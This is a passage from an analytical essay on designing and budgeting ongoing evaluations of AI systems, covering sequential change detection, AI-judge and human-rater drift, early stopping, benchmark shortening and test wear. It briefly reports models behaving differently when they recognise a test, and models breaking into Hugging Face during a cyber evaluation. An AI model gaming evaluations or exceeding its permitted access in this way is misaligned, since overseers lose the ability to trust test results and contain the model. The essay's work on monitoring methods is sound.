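| Any flag | 50 | 5 |
| Two flags in a row | 2,550 | 30 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 12 points | 301 | 10 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 23 points | 2,264 | 17 |

CUSUM with a threshold of 23 has almost as few false alarms as the two-in-a-row rule and finds the fault in 17 weeks, little more than half the time the rule takes. That is still far too long for a harm window of 30 days. A team with a short window has to accept more false alarms or collect evidence faster.

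The team can collect evidence faster without many extra runs. With a threshold of 12 points, one flag puts the sum at 11, and another within the next eleven runs triggers the alarm. The team could do those eleven runs on the day of the first flag instead of over the next eleven weeks. The mean delay would fall from about ten weeks to five and a half, and a false alarm would come about every 250 weeks instead of every 300. The extra runs need new prompts, because a badly scored prompt is likely to cause the same false alarm each time.

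To set CUSUM's scores, a team also has to assume how often the suite will flag the fault. The scores above suit a fault that the suite flags in 20% of runs. If the suite flags a fault in only 10% of runs, as with the insecure login pages, the mean delay at the 23-point threshold rises from 17 runs to 49. At 5% it is 209 runs, or four years, because passes then lower the sum faster than flags raise it. A team can run a second sum with scores suited to faults that are flagged less often, but this adds some false alarms.

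### Information per test

Any method of adding up results is limited by how much each result reveals. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures this as the average score of a test when the fault is present. For a test that flags a fault with probability *s* and a healthy model with probability *a*, it is

*K* = *s* ln(*s*/*a*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *a*)).

The unit is the *nat*, since the formula uses natural logarithms. If the team wants a false alarm only once in *G* tests on average, the mean number of tests needed to detect a fault is roughly

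ln(*G*)/*K*.

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) explains the formula in terms of accumulated evidence, which must reach ln(*G*) nats before the alarm is raised. Each test adds *K* nats on average.

For the weekly suite, *K* = 0.2 ln(10) + 0.8 ln(0.80/0.98) ≈ 0.30 nats per run. With one false alarm per 1,000 runs, the formula gives 6.9/0.30, or about 23 runs to detection. A thorough evaluation that flags 95% of faults and 1% of healthy models provides 4.2 nats. Fourteen weekly runs provide about as much information, if the suite can flag the fault at all and its misses are independent. How many runs a company should buy also depends on how much information they provide per dollar.

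Improving the probes can help more than running them more often. Doubling the suite's sensitivity to 40% triples the information from each run to 0.90 nats. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.5% instead nearly doubles the information, to 0.56 nats, even though the suite finds no more faults per run. Checking the scoring program may therefore be worth as much as running the suite twice as often.

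In a blind spot, *K* is zero, because the test flags a faulty model exactly as often as a healthy one. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, gives an example using about 590,000 payment records, some of them fraudulent. A monitor without fraud labels detected every simulated change that altered how the payments looked, but it missed changes that affected only which payments were fraudulent.

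The formula is an approximation that works best when false alarms are very rare. For the CUSUM with a threshold of 23 points, it gives 26 runs, while the exact answer is 17. It is more accurate for differences between thresholds. Raising the threshold from 12 to 23 points makes false alarms about 7.5 times rarer and adds 6.4 runs, close to the formula's 6.8. So a team can make false alarms much rarer with a fairly small added delay, which is smallest for tests that reveal a lot.

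Teams that cannot calculate the exact rate can use a guarantee from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). If the threshold is *h* nats, the mean number of runs between false alarms is at least e^*h*. This minimum can be far below the true mean. In the example, 23 points are about 4.7 nats, so the guaranteed mean is only 110 runs, while the true mean is more than twenty times higher.

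No other procedure does much better than CUSUM with the same test results. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, credits him with proving in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. Later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any limit on false alarms, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). These proofs assume that the team knows the true probabilities of the test results before and after the fault, but teams seldom know them.

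Itkin measured how much this matters in an AI system. His detectors check a language model's answer, one word fragment at a time, for the point where fabrication begins. With one false alarm per 100 fragments, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 fragments. The best detectors took an average of 11 to 13 fragments on the fabrications they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 fragments. Much of the gap arose because the detector's learned score captured less than a quarter of the information in its input. A company that estimates *K* from a few planted faults could be too optimistic by a similar factor.

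### Looking as often as one likes

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one on any healthy model. A team may instead need to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for instance if an alarm means withdrawing a product. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate doesn't do this, because the 5% applies to a single look at the data. Each time the team repeats the test on new results, it adds another chance of error.

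*Anytime-valid tests* keep their error rate however often the team looks and whenever it decides to stop. They work like a bet against the claim that the model is healthy. A gambler starts with £1. Each flag multiplies the money by 10 and each pass multiplies it by 0.816, the same likelihood ratios as before. If the model is healthy, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1,

so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, says that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20. A team that raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every run for decades. Statisticians call the gambler's changing wealth an *e-process*.

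The drawback of this guarantee is that the gambler's wealth, which is the running sum in another form, never resets. After two healthy years, the gambler would have almost nothing left to bet with when a fault appeared. Practical versions reduce this problem by basing each bet on earlier results and betting little while nothing seems wrong.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared a common significance test, repeated after each new score, with an anytime-valid test. Both tests checked whether scores from an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, had moved away from human scores for the same answers. In 60 simulated streams of scores where nothing changed, the repeated significance test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams and the anytime-valid test in 3%. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of the significance test's 60 alarms came before the change.

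Li also tried Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, after calibrating its threshold on separate streams. It raised few false alarms but detected a subtle change of judge in only 8% of streams, compared with 97% for the anytime-valid test. On a second dataset the gap was smaller, 40% against 83%. Both datasets come from one author's simulations, so they are weak evidence that the anytime-valid test is better in general. The failure of the repeated significance test is more certain, because probability theory predicts it.

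### Has the system changed, or the judge?

AI judges make frequent testing affordable, since people can't grade every answer. The cheapest judges can miss the problems that matter, so Li's monitor runs a cheap judge on every answer and, on a sample, a judge that costs eight times as much per answer. The monitor keeps a separate e-process for each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing.

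In the main experiment, the helpfulness of creative writing fell after the 300th of 1,200 answers, in a way that the cheap judge couldn't detect. Li sampled answers for the expensive judge in two ways. One used a fixed rate, and the other started at a low rate and raised it as evidence of a problem accumulated, a small automatic form of escalation. None of these monitors raised a false alarm.

| Use of the expensive judge | Median delay in answers, where detected | Changes missed | Cost relative to using it on every answer |
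|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 2% | 750 | 95% | 0.21 |
| Rising from 5% | 710 | 82% | 0.23 |
| Rising from 10% | 706 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Fixed at 10% | 789 | 98% | 0.24 |
| Fixed at 20% | about 660 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Fixed at 30% | about 585 | 28% | 0.43 |
| Every answer | 327 | 2% | 1.00 |

Li emphasises that the monitor can detect the change at about a third of the full cost, but misses it about half of the time. Escalation costs somewhat less than a fixed rate, though Li calls the result on this faint change a tie. Pooling all topics into one average was much worse. With the expensive judge used on up to 30% of answers, the pooled monitor missed the change in every stream.

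This all assumes the expensive judge stays the same. If the provider updates the judge and it becomes stricter, scores fall even though the product has not changed. A running sum makes this worse because a constant error accumulates until it triggers an alarm, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many tests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources of drift around a model, including its tools, retrieval system, user feedback and rules for refusing requests.

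To separate the two causes, Li sets aside "anchors", a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores these, and a second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. The answers and the human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap must come from the judge. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon after, the team attributes the problem to the judge.

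Li tested this with two real changes of judge. The first, a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another, raised scores slightly. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 streams. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 answers, it detected the switch in only four. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores.

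For the second change, a harder test, Li told the same judge to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt, which pushed the main monitor towards a false alarm. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams when it waited up to 300 extra answers for the anchors to show the change, and in 91 when it waited for only 50. The whole system cost about 70% as much as using the expensive judge on everything, so the saving is modest once the judge must be monitored too.

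In half of those 120 streams the product had also become worse, but blaming the judge still counts as correct under the method. Li reasons that a changed judge can't be trusted to assess the product. A team that gets this verdict should therefore re-check the product after recalibrating the judge.

### Human raters drift too

Replacing AI judges with people doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and Esposito found that a change of reviewers almost completely hid an improvement in the job-interviewing agent they studied. One reviewer scored every batch from March to August 2026. A second joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. On the same batches, his scores on the overall index were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's.

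The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for who scored them, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 a month, and a total improvement of 0.53 standard deviations over the period. A stricter reviewer had arrived while the agent was improving, which nearly cancelled out the improvement in the raw scores. If the agent had stayed the same, his arrival would have lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, and a CUSUM would probably have reported a fault.

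The second reviewer was harsher than the first about slow responses, by 1.40 standard deviations, but close to the first on conversation structure. He also reported fewer critical failures. A single correction for strictness would therefore not have been enough, and a company that used one could repair the wrong part of its agent.

The adjustment was possible only because the two reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one reviewer score part of every batch and that two reviewers share some of each batch. They add that a new version of an AI judge is in effect a new reviewer, so a company should have the old and new versions score the same answers before switching.

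Some doubt remains about the improvement itself. The first reviewer's scores alone rose by a similar 0.124 a month, which supports the adjustment. But if both reviewers had become more lenient over time, the data would look the same. Software jobs also rose from 17% to 27% of the interviews between March and May.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

Adding up results as they arrive can also shorten a single evaluation. Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to run each task, and some then keep repeating tasks whose result is already clear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a free tool that stops these repeats early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

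After each batch of runs, optstop estimates a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops when the range is narrower than a limit the evaluator sets, such as 5 percentage points, or when more runs no longer narrow it. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end. Optstop applies these rules to repetitions of a single task and to whole groups of tasks.

Stopping an evaluation once the range around the estimated success rate is narrow enough could be dangerous when successes are rare, because a long run of failures quickly produces a narrow range near zero. If a model can build a working cyberattack once in 200 attempts, that one success may be the most important result of the evaluation. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit, so the range has to be five times narrower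 before testing stops.

As a simplified example, suppose the attempts are independent, all success rates are equally plausible at the start, and the tool uses a 97% range with a limit of 5 percentage points. Without the safeguard, the tool would stop after 68 failures in a row, and the model with a success rate of one in 200 would have had only a 29% chance of succeeding at least once by then. With the safeguard, the tool would continue to 348 attempts, and that chance would rise to 83%. The safeguard would hardly help for a success rate of one in 10,000.

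In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested optstop in nine settings, with three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. Each evaluation had about 2,000 planned runs, usually ten for each of 200 tasks. The researchers completed all the runs, then checked where the tool would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the final score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

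These savings may not carry over to tests for dangerous capabilities. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so the safeguard for rare successes was never triggered, although Pilditch checked it separately. The possible savings are also smaller for evaluations planned with fewer than ten repetitions.

The tool controls how narrow its range is, but the range may not contain the true value. In one set of simulations, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Evaluators also need to present tasks in random order, and the model must stay the same throughout. If the provider updates the model during a long evaluation, the early results come from a different model and the decision to stop may be wrong.

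## How should a fixed budget be divided between frequent and thorough tests?

The right division depends partly on prices, which differ by a factor of millions across AI tests. Li found that a cheap AI judge scores one answer for $0.0002 and an expensive one for $0.0016. At those prices, scoring all 500 answers from the Monday suite would cost about 10 cents or 78 cents, plus the cost of generating the answers. Human reviewers cost far more, with the firm that Zhang and Esposito studied paying them an average of $7,806 a month, or roughly $13 for each interview recording they scored.

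AI agents are expensive to test because each task takes many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the platform where developers share models and data, lists what it costs to test one agent on various benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks:

| Benchmark | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | $0.31 to $180 |
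| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 programming problems) | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench (75 machine-learning competitions) | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers) | about $9,500 |

These figures cover computing and automated grading, but not the salaries of the people who build the tasks or read the transcripts. One run is also often not enough. On one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports testing nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Automated tests can still be quick. The leaderboard's software cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once.

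Tests for dangerous capabilities can cost even more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes an evaluation company whose client asked for a harder cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy details of unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Time and access can also limit testers. Axios reports that they sometimes have only days with a model before its release and often share a single connection with a usage cap.

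Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Cottier also found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. A capability that only a well-funded tester can draw out today may therefore soon be cheap for many users, which is a reason to pay for some thorough tests early.

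A thorough evaluation can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during a cyber evaluation. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. During such a halt, a company with no other cyber tests would learn nothing new about its models' cyber capabilities. Cheap tests that give the model no tools or network access carry less risk, and a team can run them first to judge how much containment the thorough evaluation needs.

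### How often to run a test

Zhang and Esposito offer a simple model for choosing the interval between tests. An agent's reliability drifts at random, so the team's uncertainty about it, measured as a variance, grows by *q* each week after an evaluation. One evaluation costs *c*, and each unit of variance costs the firm *k* a week, because a team that doesn't know the agent's true state makes worse repairs. If an evaluation removes nearly all the uncertainty, the variance climbs from zero to *qh* over an interval of *h* weeks, and averages *qh*/2. The total cost per week is then

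*c*/*h* + *kqh*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*h*² + *kq*/2, equals zero, so the best interval is

*h* = √(2*c*/(*kq*)).

Suppose an evaluation costs a company $5,000, each unit of variance costs it $2,000 a week, and the variance grows by 0.05 a week. The best interval between evaluations is then √(10,000/100), or 10 weeks. At that interval, the company spends $500 a week on testing and loses another $500 a week to uncertainty. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval, so a company that spends much more on testing than it loses to uncertainty is testing too often.

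Because of the square root, a company should run a test that is a hundred times cheaper ten times as often. A $50 test would run every week, and the total cost would fall from $1,000 a week to $100. This assumes that the cheap test's sampling error is small compared with the drift between tests, which is less likely when tests are only a week apart. If one run of the $50 test has a sampling variance of 0.5, ten times a week's drift, the full version of the formula puts the best interval at about three days and the total cost at about $324 a week. That is still about a third of the thorough test's cost, rather than a tenth. The formula also assumes that errors are independent from run to run, so it doesn't cover an error that recurs in every run.

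The cost *c* should also include the risk of an accident. If an evaluation has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage, its expected cost rises by $10,000. The company should then run the $5,000 evaluation every 17 weeks instead of every 10, unless it can make the evaluation safer for less than the accidents would cost.

The exact testing interval matters little, since testing half or twice as often as the formula recommends raises the total cost by only 25%. This helps because *q* is hard to estimate. For the interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito estimate the standard deviation of a week's unexplained movement at 0.086 on their reliability index, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.041 to 0.180. The best testing interval is inversely proportional to this standard deviation, so the longest one consistent with the data is more than four times the shortest.

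They did not calculate the best testing interval for the firm because they knew neither the cost of a batch nor the cost of uncertainty. Their five-week figure estimates how long an evaluation stays informative, and its confidence interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Nearly all the unexplained movement in the index came from a single jump in late May, and without that jump the data are consistent with no drift between updates. I would read the estimate as a warning about relying on old results rather than as a testing schedule.

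If a system changes mainly in jumps, part of the budget should go to tests run straight after each update, since a company knows when it releases its own updates. It also needs regular tests to catch changes it doesn't know about, such as a supplier altering a model without changing its name.

### Money for repairs

All this holds only if someone can act on the results. In Zhang and Esposito's model, a test that can't change the company's repairs has no value, however accurate it is.

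In their example, an agent has two possible faults. Exactly one is real and would cost the firm 10, and each repair costs 1. A firm that can make only one repair has to guess if it doesn't test, and gains 4 on average. With a test it repairs the right fault and gains 9, so the test is worth 5. A firm that can make both repairs gains 8 without a test and 9 with one, so the test is worth only 1. A firm that can make no repairs gains nothing either way. Testing is therefore most valuable when engineers can fix some problems but not all of them.

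The firm in the study may have needed repairs more than further testing. Reviewers delivered findings about every two weeks, but engineers released only three updates affecting the agent's behaviour in five months. This is weak evidence, because the engineers may have bundled many changes into each release. Still, a company with a long list of confirmed faults should probably hire another engineer before it buys another evaluation. Some repairs are quick, such as returning to the previous version of a model, and a company that can do this within a day gets much more from frequent tests.

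Even with good records, it is hard to tell whether a testing programme pays for itself. By September, the firm was receiving 428 fewer interview complaints a month than Zhang and Esposito projected from its figures for May. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, testing covers the reviewers' pay as long as it caused at least 18% of that reduction. Zhang and Esposito could not establish how much it caused, because the firm had tested the agent throughout and they had no comparison without testing.

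### Information per dollar

A company can compare tests by how much information each provides for its price. The thorough evaluation has 95% sensitivity, and each run of the weekly suite has 20%. If the suite's misses are independent, one evaluation provides about as much information as 14 runs, so it is the better buy only if it costs less than they do. If it costs as much as 100 runs, the suite provides about seven times as much information per dollar.

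The rule ignores the wait for the next test, which is longer when a company has to save up for an expensive one. For a test with cost *c* and sensitivity *s*, a fixed budget gives a mean detection delay proportional to

*c*(1/*s* − 1/2).

The bracketed term is 4.5 for the suite and about 0.55 for the evaluation. By this measure, the suite finds faults sooner if the evaluation costs more than about eight runs. But this calculation leaves out false alarms, which count against the suite, so the break-even price is probably between eight and 14 runs.

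Both figures depend heavily on independence. *Enough is enough*, an analysis of diminishing returns in benchmarks, makes the same point about individual questions. Their information adds up in full only if nothing except the model's overall ability links its answers. Otherwise, the total must be reduced by what the analysis calls a deflation factor. The suite provides no information about a fault it cannot detect, so for such a fault the evaluation is the better use of the budget, whatever it costs.

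### Letting probes trigger evaluations

A company can use the cheap test to decide when to pay for the expensive one. Suppose one run of the suite costs 1 and an evaluation costs 100. Two scheduled evaluations a year cost 200. If the company instead runs the suite every week and orders an evaluation after every flag, it pays 52 for the suite. In a year without faults, a 2% false positive rate triggers 1.04 evaluations on average, which cost another 104, so the total is 156.

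This programme is also faster. The suite flags a fault in 20% of runs and the specialists confirm it 95% of the time, so the chance of a confirmed finding is 19% each week. The mean delay is 7 × (1/0.19 − 1/2), or about 33 days, compared with 101 days for the scheduled evaluations. If the specialists take four weeks to report, both delays rise by 28 days. They might finish sooner after a flag, because they know where to look.

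The figure of 156 is slightly too low because it excludes the cost of confirming real faults. Each one adds about 105, assuming the specialists miss one fault in 20 and have to return after another flag. With one fault every two years, the average annual cost would be about 208, roughly the same as for two scheduled evaluations. The saving also depends on the false positive rate. Even without faults, the programme would cost 312 at a rate of 5%, and it is cheaper than the scheduled evaluations only below about 2.8%.

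A cheap second check helps a lot. After a flag, the team runs the suite up to 11 more times that day with new prompts and calls in the specialists only if there is a second flag. The cost in a year without faults falls to about 83, and the mean delay rises by only about four days. That leaves enough money for one scheduled evaluation a year. The table compares the four programmes, assuming that specialists called in after a flag examine only the problem it points to. Delays exclude the time the specialists need to report.

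| Programme | Cost in a year without faults | Mean delay, faults the suite can flag | Mean delay, blind-spot faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scheduled evaluations | 200 | 101 days | 101 days |
| Weekly suite, evaluation after any flag | 156 | 33 days | never found |
| Weekly suite, evaluation after a second flag | 83 | 37 days | never found |
| The same, plus one scheduled evaluation | 183 | 33 days | 201 days |

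### Faults that trigger nothing

The last column shows why escalation can't be the whole programme. The suite never flags a fault in its blind spot, so nobody calls the specialists. Moving the money for one scheduled evaluation to the suite cuts the mean delay for visible faults by two thirds but doubles it for blind-spot faults. The mixed programme has a shorter mean delay across all faults if fewer than about 40% of them lie in the blind spot. Few companies will know that share. If blind-spot faults are more harmful than visible ones, the share must be even smaller for the mixed programme to be the better choice.

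False alarms can provide some accidental protection. If the specialists examined the whole model after every flag, each false alarm would be a random inspection, and the second programme in the table would find blind-spot faults after about a year on average. A team that improves its suite until false alarms are rare loses these inspections and should replace them deliberately.

The team can run thorough evaluations on fixed dates or at random. If each week has a one in 52 chance of an evaluation, the average cost is the same as for one evaluation a year, but the mean delay for blind-spot faults rises from 201 days to about 380, because some gaps between evaluations are much longer than others. The team therefore needs a reason other than speed or cost to choose random dates, such as a concern that people or models will prepare for a known date.

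Li's monitor also keeps a minimum of random checks by the expensive judge, even when nothing looks wrong. If this minimum is too small, the monitor can miss faint problems. The evidence for adding more checks has to include the expensive judge's scores, because the cheap judge can't detect the problem. Li also tried rules that relied on the cheap judge to decide when to escalate. One detected the problem only by spending almost 90% of the full cost, and another never reacted because the cheap judge rated the bad answers too highly.

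Random checks also help estimate how many faulty answers the probe misses. Suppose a suite flags 30 of 1,000 answers, and people confirm that 12 of the 30 are faulty. If they read only the flagged answers, they find no misses, and the suite's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If they also read a random tenth of the other 970 and find two faulty answers, this suggests that the suite missed about 20 in all. It then caught about 12 of 32 faulty answers, a sensitivity of 38%. Because the sample contains only two misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 80%, but even this rough estimate is better than the apparent 100%.

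This method works poorly for whole models because evaluations find too few faults. A yearly evaluation that finds a fault every other year would take decades to give a usable estimate, so a company still needs planted faults to measure its suite. Scheduled evaluations can improve the suite more directly, since the team can turn every fault the specialists find into new prompts.

### Making the probes cheaper

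Most benchmark questions are largely redundant. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, reports that for several widely used benchmarks, a subset with fewer than 20% of the questions gives nearly the same result as the full set. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the cost of ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks 100-fold to 200-fold without much change in how models rank, but agent benchmarks only two-fold to 3.5-fold. No general shortcut exists for benchmarks in which the agent has to train other models.

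Many of these methods use item response theory, which test designers in education developed. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

and the question's information about the model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). This is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A question that it answers correctly 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information, so a tester can drop most of the very easy and very hard questions.

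Adaptive tests choose each question based on earlier answers. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), the next question is harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. Stanford's *Evaluating AI language models just got more effective and efficient* describes a similar method that halved costs, and in some cases cut them by more than 80%. The method also detected the kind of gradual change that a weekly suite should pick up, as GPT-3.5's safety improved and then declined in several versions during 2023.

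Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. They counted a shortened test as good enough if its ranking of ten unfamiliar models correlated above 0.90 with the full benchmark's. Where a shortened test met this standard, it used at least 80% fewer prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, it cut up to 99.9% of the 5,694 prompts, leaving fewer than ten. A fixed selection of prompts, the same for every model, did almost as well.

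Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive tests take longer, because they choose questions one after another instead of running them all at once, and that they make models harder to compare directly, because different models answer different questions. A company that wants to compare results from week to week may prefer a fixed set of questions. For agents, *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes keeping all the tasks but stopping each run partway and predicting its outcome.

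A more serious problem with using shortened benchmarks to watch for faults is that researchers mostly judge them by whether they rank models correctly, while a company monitoring one model needs to know whether it has deteriorated or become dangerous. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks on most of the benchmarks and preserved the rankings well, even for new agents. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. The best predictions from any of the selection methods Ndzomga compared explained 90% of the variation in scores under the easiest conditions but only 54% under the hardest. Ndzomga therefore advises against the method when a tester needs to make claims about absolute capability.

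The method also removes tasks that hardly any agent can solve. These add mostly noise to a ranking, but a sudden success on one might be the first sign of a dangerous new capability. Similarly, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded prompts that nearly all models answered the same way when they built their fixed selections. If every earlier model refused a request, the prompt doesn't help rank those models, but it could reveal a fault introduced in a later one.

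Shortened tests are least reliable for models unlike those used to design them. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from a few questions, using 19 benchmarks. All 11 depended on the new model resembling earlier ones, and their accuracy fell markedly for stronger models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which studies how to choose a few benchmarks from many, leaves open how quickly a selection goes out of date and suggests occasional full evaluations. Ndzomga also recommends running the full benchmark to check for drift and after any large jump in capability.

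A weekly suite should therefore keep some of the hardest tasks and some prompts that every earlier model handled safely, even though they add almost nothing to a ranking. Running them costs little compared with false alarms. In the simplest escalation programme, the suite accounts for only 52 of the 156 spent in a year without faults, so making it free would save no more than halving its false positive rate would.

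## What happens when the tested model adapts to the tests?

A test can lose sensitivity even if nobody changes it, because the models it checks keep changing. Its prompts or their answers can leak into the training data of later models. Developers can choose between versions of a model by their test scores, or train a model until it passes. The model can also recognise the test and behave differently than it would with a user.

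| | Who adapts | How fast | Does frequent testing speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | The model, during training | With each new training run | Hardly, unless running the test also spreads its prompts |
| Selection or training by score | The developer | With each decision based on a result | Yes |
| Recognition of the test | The model, during the test | With each new generation of models | Not directly, but a test in long use meets more capable models |

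### How much a worn test can find

The earlier formulas gave the Monday suite the same sensitivity in every run. Suppose instead that each use leaves it with a fraction *r* of the sensitivity it had before. The first run has sensitivity *s*, the second *sr*, the third *sr*², and the chance that *n* runs find a fault is

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *sr*)(1 − *sr*²) … (1 − *sr*^(*n*−1)).

The table shows the result for a suite that starts at *s* = 0.2.

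| Runs | No wear | Keeps 90% per use | Keeps 70% per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 53% | 42% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 50% |
| 26 | over 99% | 86% | 51% |
| Endless | 100% | 88% | 51% |

Repeating a suite endlessly would find every fault if its sensitivity stayed constant. Wear prevents this because the sensitivities of all future runs add up to a finite total, *s*/(1 − *r*). For example, a suite that starts with a sensitivity of 20% and keeps 90% of it after each use has a total of 2, the same as ten fresh runs. The chance of ever finding a given fault is limited to roughly 1 − e^(−*s*/(1 − *r*)), which is one or two percentage points too low in this example.

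The table also assumes that the suite is fresh when the fault appears, but running it before then also reduces its sensitivity. If a suite keeps 90% of its sensitivity after each use and the team has already run it on 26 Mondays before the fault appears, its sensitivity will have fallen to 1.3%. Even if the team kept running it forever after that, it would find only 12% of new faults.

If the suite wears out with time rather than use, the advice reverses. Suppose its sensitivity halves every six months whether or not anyone runs it. Weekly runs would eventually find over 99.9% of the faults present at the start, and monthly runs about 86%. The team should run the suite as often as its budget allows while the suite still works. The rates of 90% and 70% are illustrative, so a company would have to test its suite on planted faults from time to time to learn its own rate.

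### What each score gives away

Repeated use makes a test less informative, and this is easiest to see when developers act on the scores. Suppose the company's engineers try one small change to the model each week and keep it only if the suite's score rises. None of the changes has any real effect, but each gains or loses two of the 500 prompts, with equal probability. After 26 weeks the engineers have kept about 13 changes and the score has risen by about 26 prompts, or 5.2 percentage points, but the model is no better for users. With half-yearly results, the engineers could have made only one such decision in that time.

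Statisticians call this overfitting to the holdout set, the data a developer keeps out of training to check the result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that it happens easily when analysts choose each new hypothesis after seeing the last result, and they proposed several ways to limit it. One is to measure how much the analyst could have learned from the reported results.

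A simple version of the argument goes as follows. For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its score on *n* random prompts differs from its true pass rate by more than *ε* with probability at most 2e^(−2*nε*²). A developer who reacts only to the reported results can end up with at most one model for each possible sequence of reports. If there are *N* possible sequences, the probability that any of those models has such a misleading score is at most *N* times as large. Setting it to 5% and solving for *ε* gives

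*ε* = √(ln(40*N*)/(2*n*)).

For the 500-prompt suite over 26 weeks, the guaranteed margin of error depends heavily on what the engineers see:

| What the engineers see | Possible sequences of reports | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6 points |
| Only the first flag, if there is one | 27 | 8 points |
| Pass or fail every week | 67 million | 15 points |
| The exact score every week | 501^26 | 41 points |

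With exact scores, the suite would need roughly 20,000 prompts to guarantee the 8-point margin. That guarantee covers the worst case, and the engineers in the example gained only 5.2 points even though they saw every score. The formula also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the use that matters.

Adding noise to the reported scores also slows the leak of information about the test set. Dwork and colleagues borrowed from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics so that no single record has much influence on the answer. Their reusable holdout compares the developer's score on the training data with the score on the test set. If the two roughly agree, the method returns only the training score, which reveals very little about the test set. If they disagree, it returns the test score with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. *The Generic Holdout*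 (2018) puts the limit at a number of bad hypotheses that grows with the square of the test set's size, so doubling the test set allows about four times as many.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants can submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. Its algorithm reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. The algorithm held up against deliberate attacks and worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition, but it gives weaker protection if one contestant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts, and about eightfold each time the organisers want to halve the error. A company whose ten product teams all consult the same suite is much like a contestant with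 ten accounts.

This suggests that the people who run the Monday suite should record exact scores to track trends but give the engineers only flags. But engineers need details to repair a fault, and every detail also helps them fit the model to the suite.

### Has this happened in practice?

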